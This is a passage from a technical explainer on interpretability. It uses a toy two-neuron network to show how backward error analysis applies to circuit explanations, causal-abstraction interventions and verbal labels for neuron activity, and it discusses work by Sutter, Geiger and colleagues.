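The effect on the input backward error is larger. The changed input must satisfy 2h₁ + 0.25 × 5 = 8 under the intervention, so h₁ = 3.375. The output must also be 8 without the intervention, so h₂ must already be 5. The only such input is about (4.19, −0.81), which is 2.17 away from A. If we also require a match when h₂ is set to zero, h₁ would have to equal both 3.375 and 4, so no input works.

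| Conditions on A | Backward error in the input | Backward error in the output weights |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Also match with h₂ = 5 | 69% | 12.4% |
| Also match with h₂ = 5 and h₂ = 0 | Does not exist | 12.4% |

Interventions make it much harder for a circuit to get a small backward error by matching a single output. They have to be realistic, though, because swapping activations can create a combination that no input produces.

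Causal abstraction has its own weakness in how it translates activations into the explanation's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the translation can be any function, then under fairly mild assumptions any network matches any algorithm. In its experiments, flexible translations reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the names task in language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Allowing any translation is like allowing any change to the data in backward error analysis.

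Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear translations, but networks may store some information in other ways. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler translations were enough later in training, so a high score is stronger evidence if the translation is simple. A circuit made of the network's own components needs no translation.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) reply that a good explanation should also predict what the network does on new inputs. If researchers explain how a model checks whether a price in dollars lies between two limits, the same explanation should work for prices in Turkish lira. A contrived translation that fits only the original prompts would probably fail.

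### Verbal labels

Researchers also describe components in words, as when they call an attention head a "name mover". Backward error requires a norm, and verbal descriptions don't have one. "Active on even numbers" and "active on odd numbers" differ by one word but describe opposite behavior on every whole number. The analysis therefore applies to a circuit's components, connections and activations, but not to their labels.

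One reply is that we can test a label by turning it into a rule that predicts activations. Suppose someone labels h₁ in the two-neuron network "active when the inputs have a positive sum". The label correctly predicts that h₁ is active on both A and B. To predict how active it is, we have to add a number, such as its average activation of 2.5.

We then replace h₁ with 2.5 and run the rest of the network. The output falls from 8.5 to 5.5 on A and rises from 3.25 to 6.25 on B, so the forward errors are 35% and 92%. The backward error in the input is 33% on A. The label "equal to the sum of the inputs when that is positive, and otherwise zero" gives no error. The first label was right about when the neuron is active but left out most of what it does.

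However, these are errors in the rule, not in the label it was based on. The first label doesn't specify the value 2.5, and another researcher could turn the same label into a different rule. A very flexible rule could also make almost any label fit, much as a flexible translation can make any algorithm fit.

Predicting activations is also not enough to show that a label is correct. Geiger and colleagues set three conditions for saying that an activation represents a property. The activation must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and the activation must be able to misrepresent the property.

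Predicting activations with a rule tests only whether the information is present, so testing the other two conditions requires interventions. On the input (−1, −1), for example, both neurons are inactive and the output is 0. If we set h₁ to 2.5, the output becomes 5, the same as for the input (1.25, 1.25), whose sum is 2.5.
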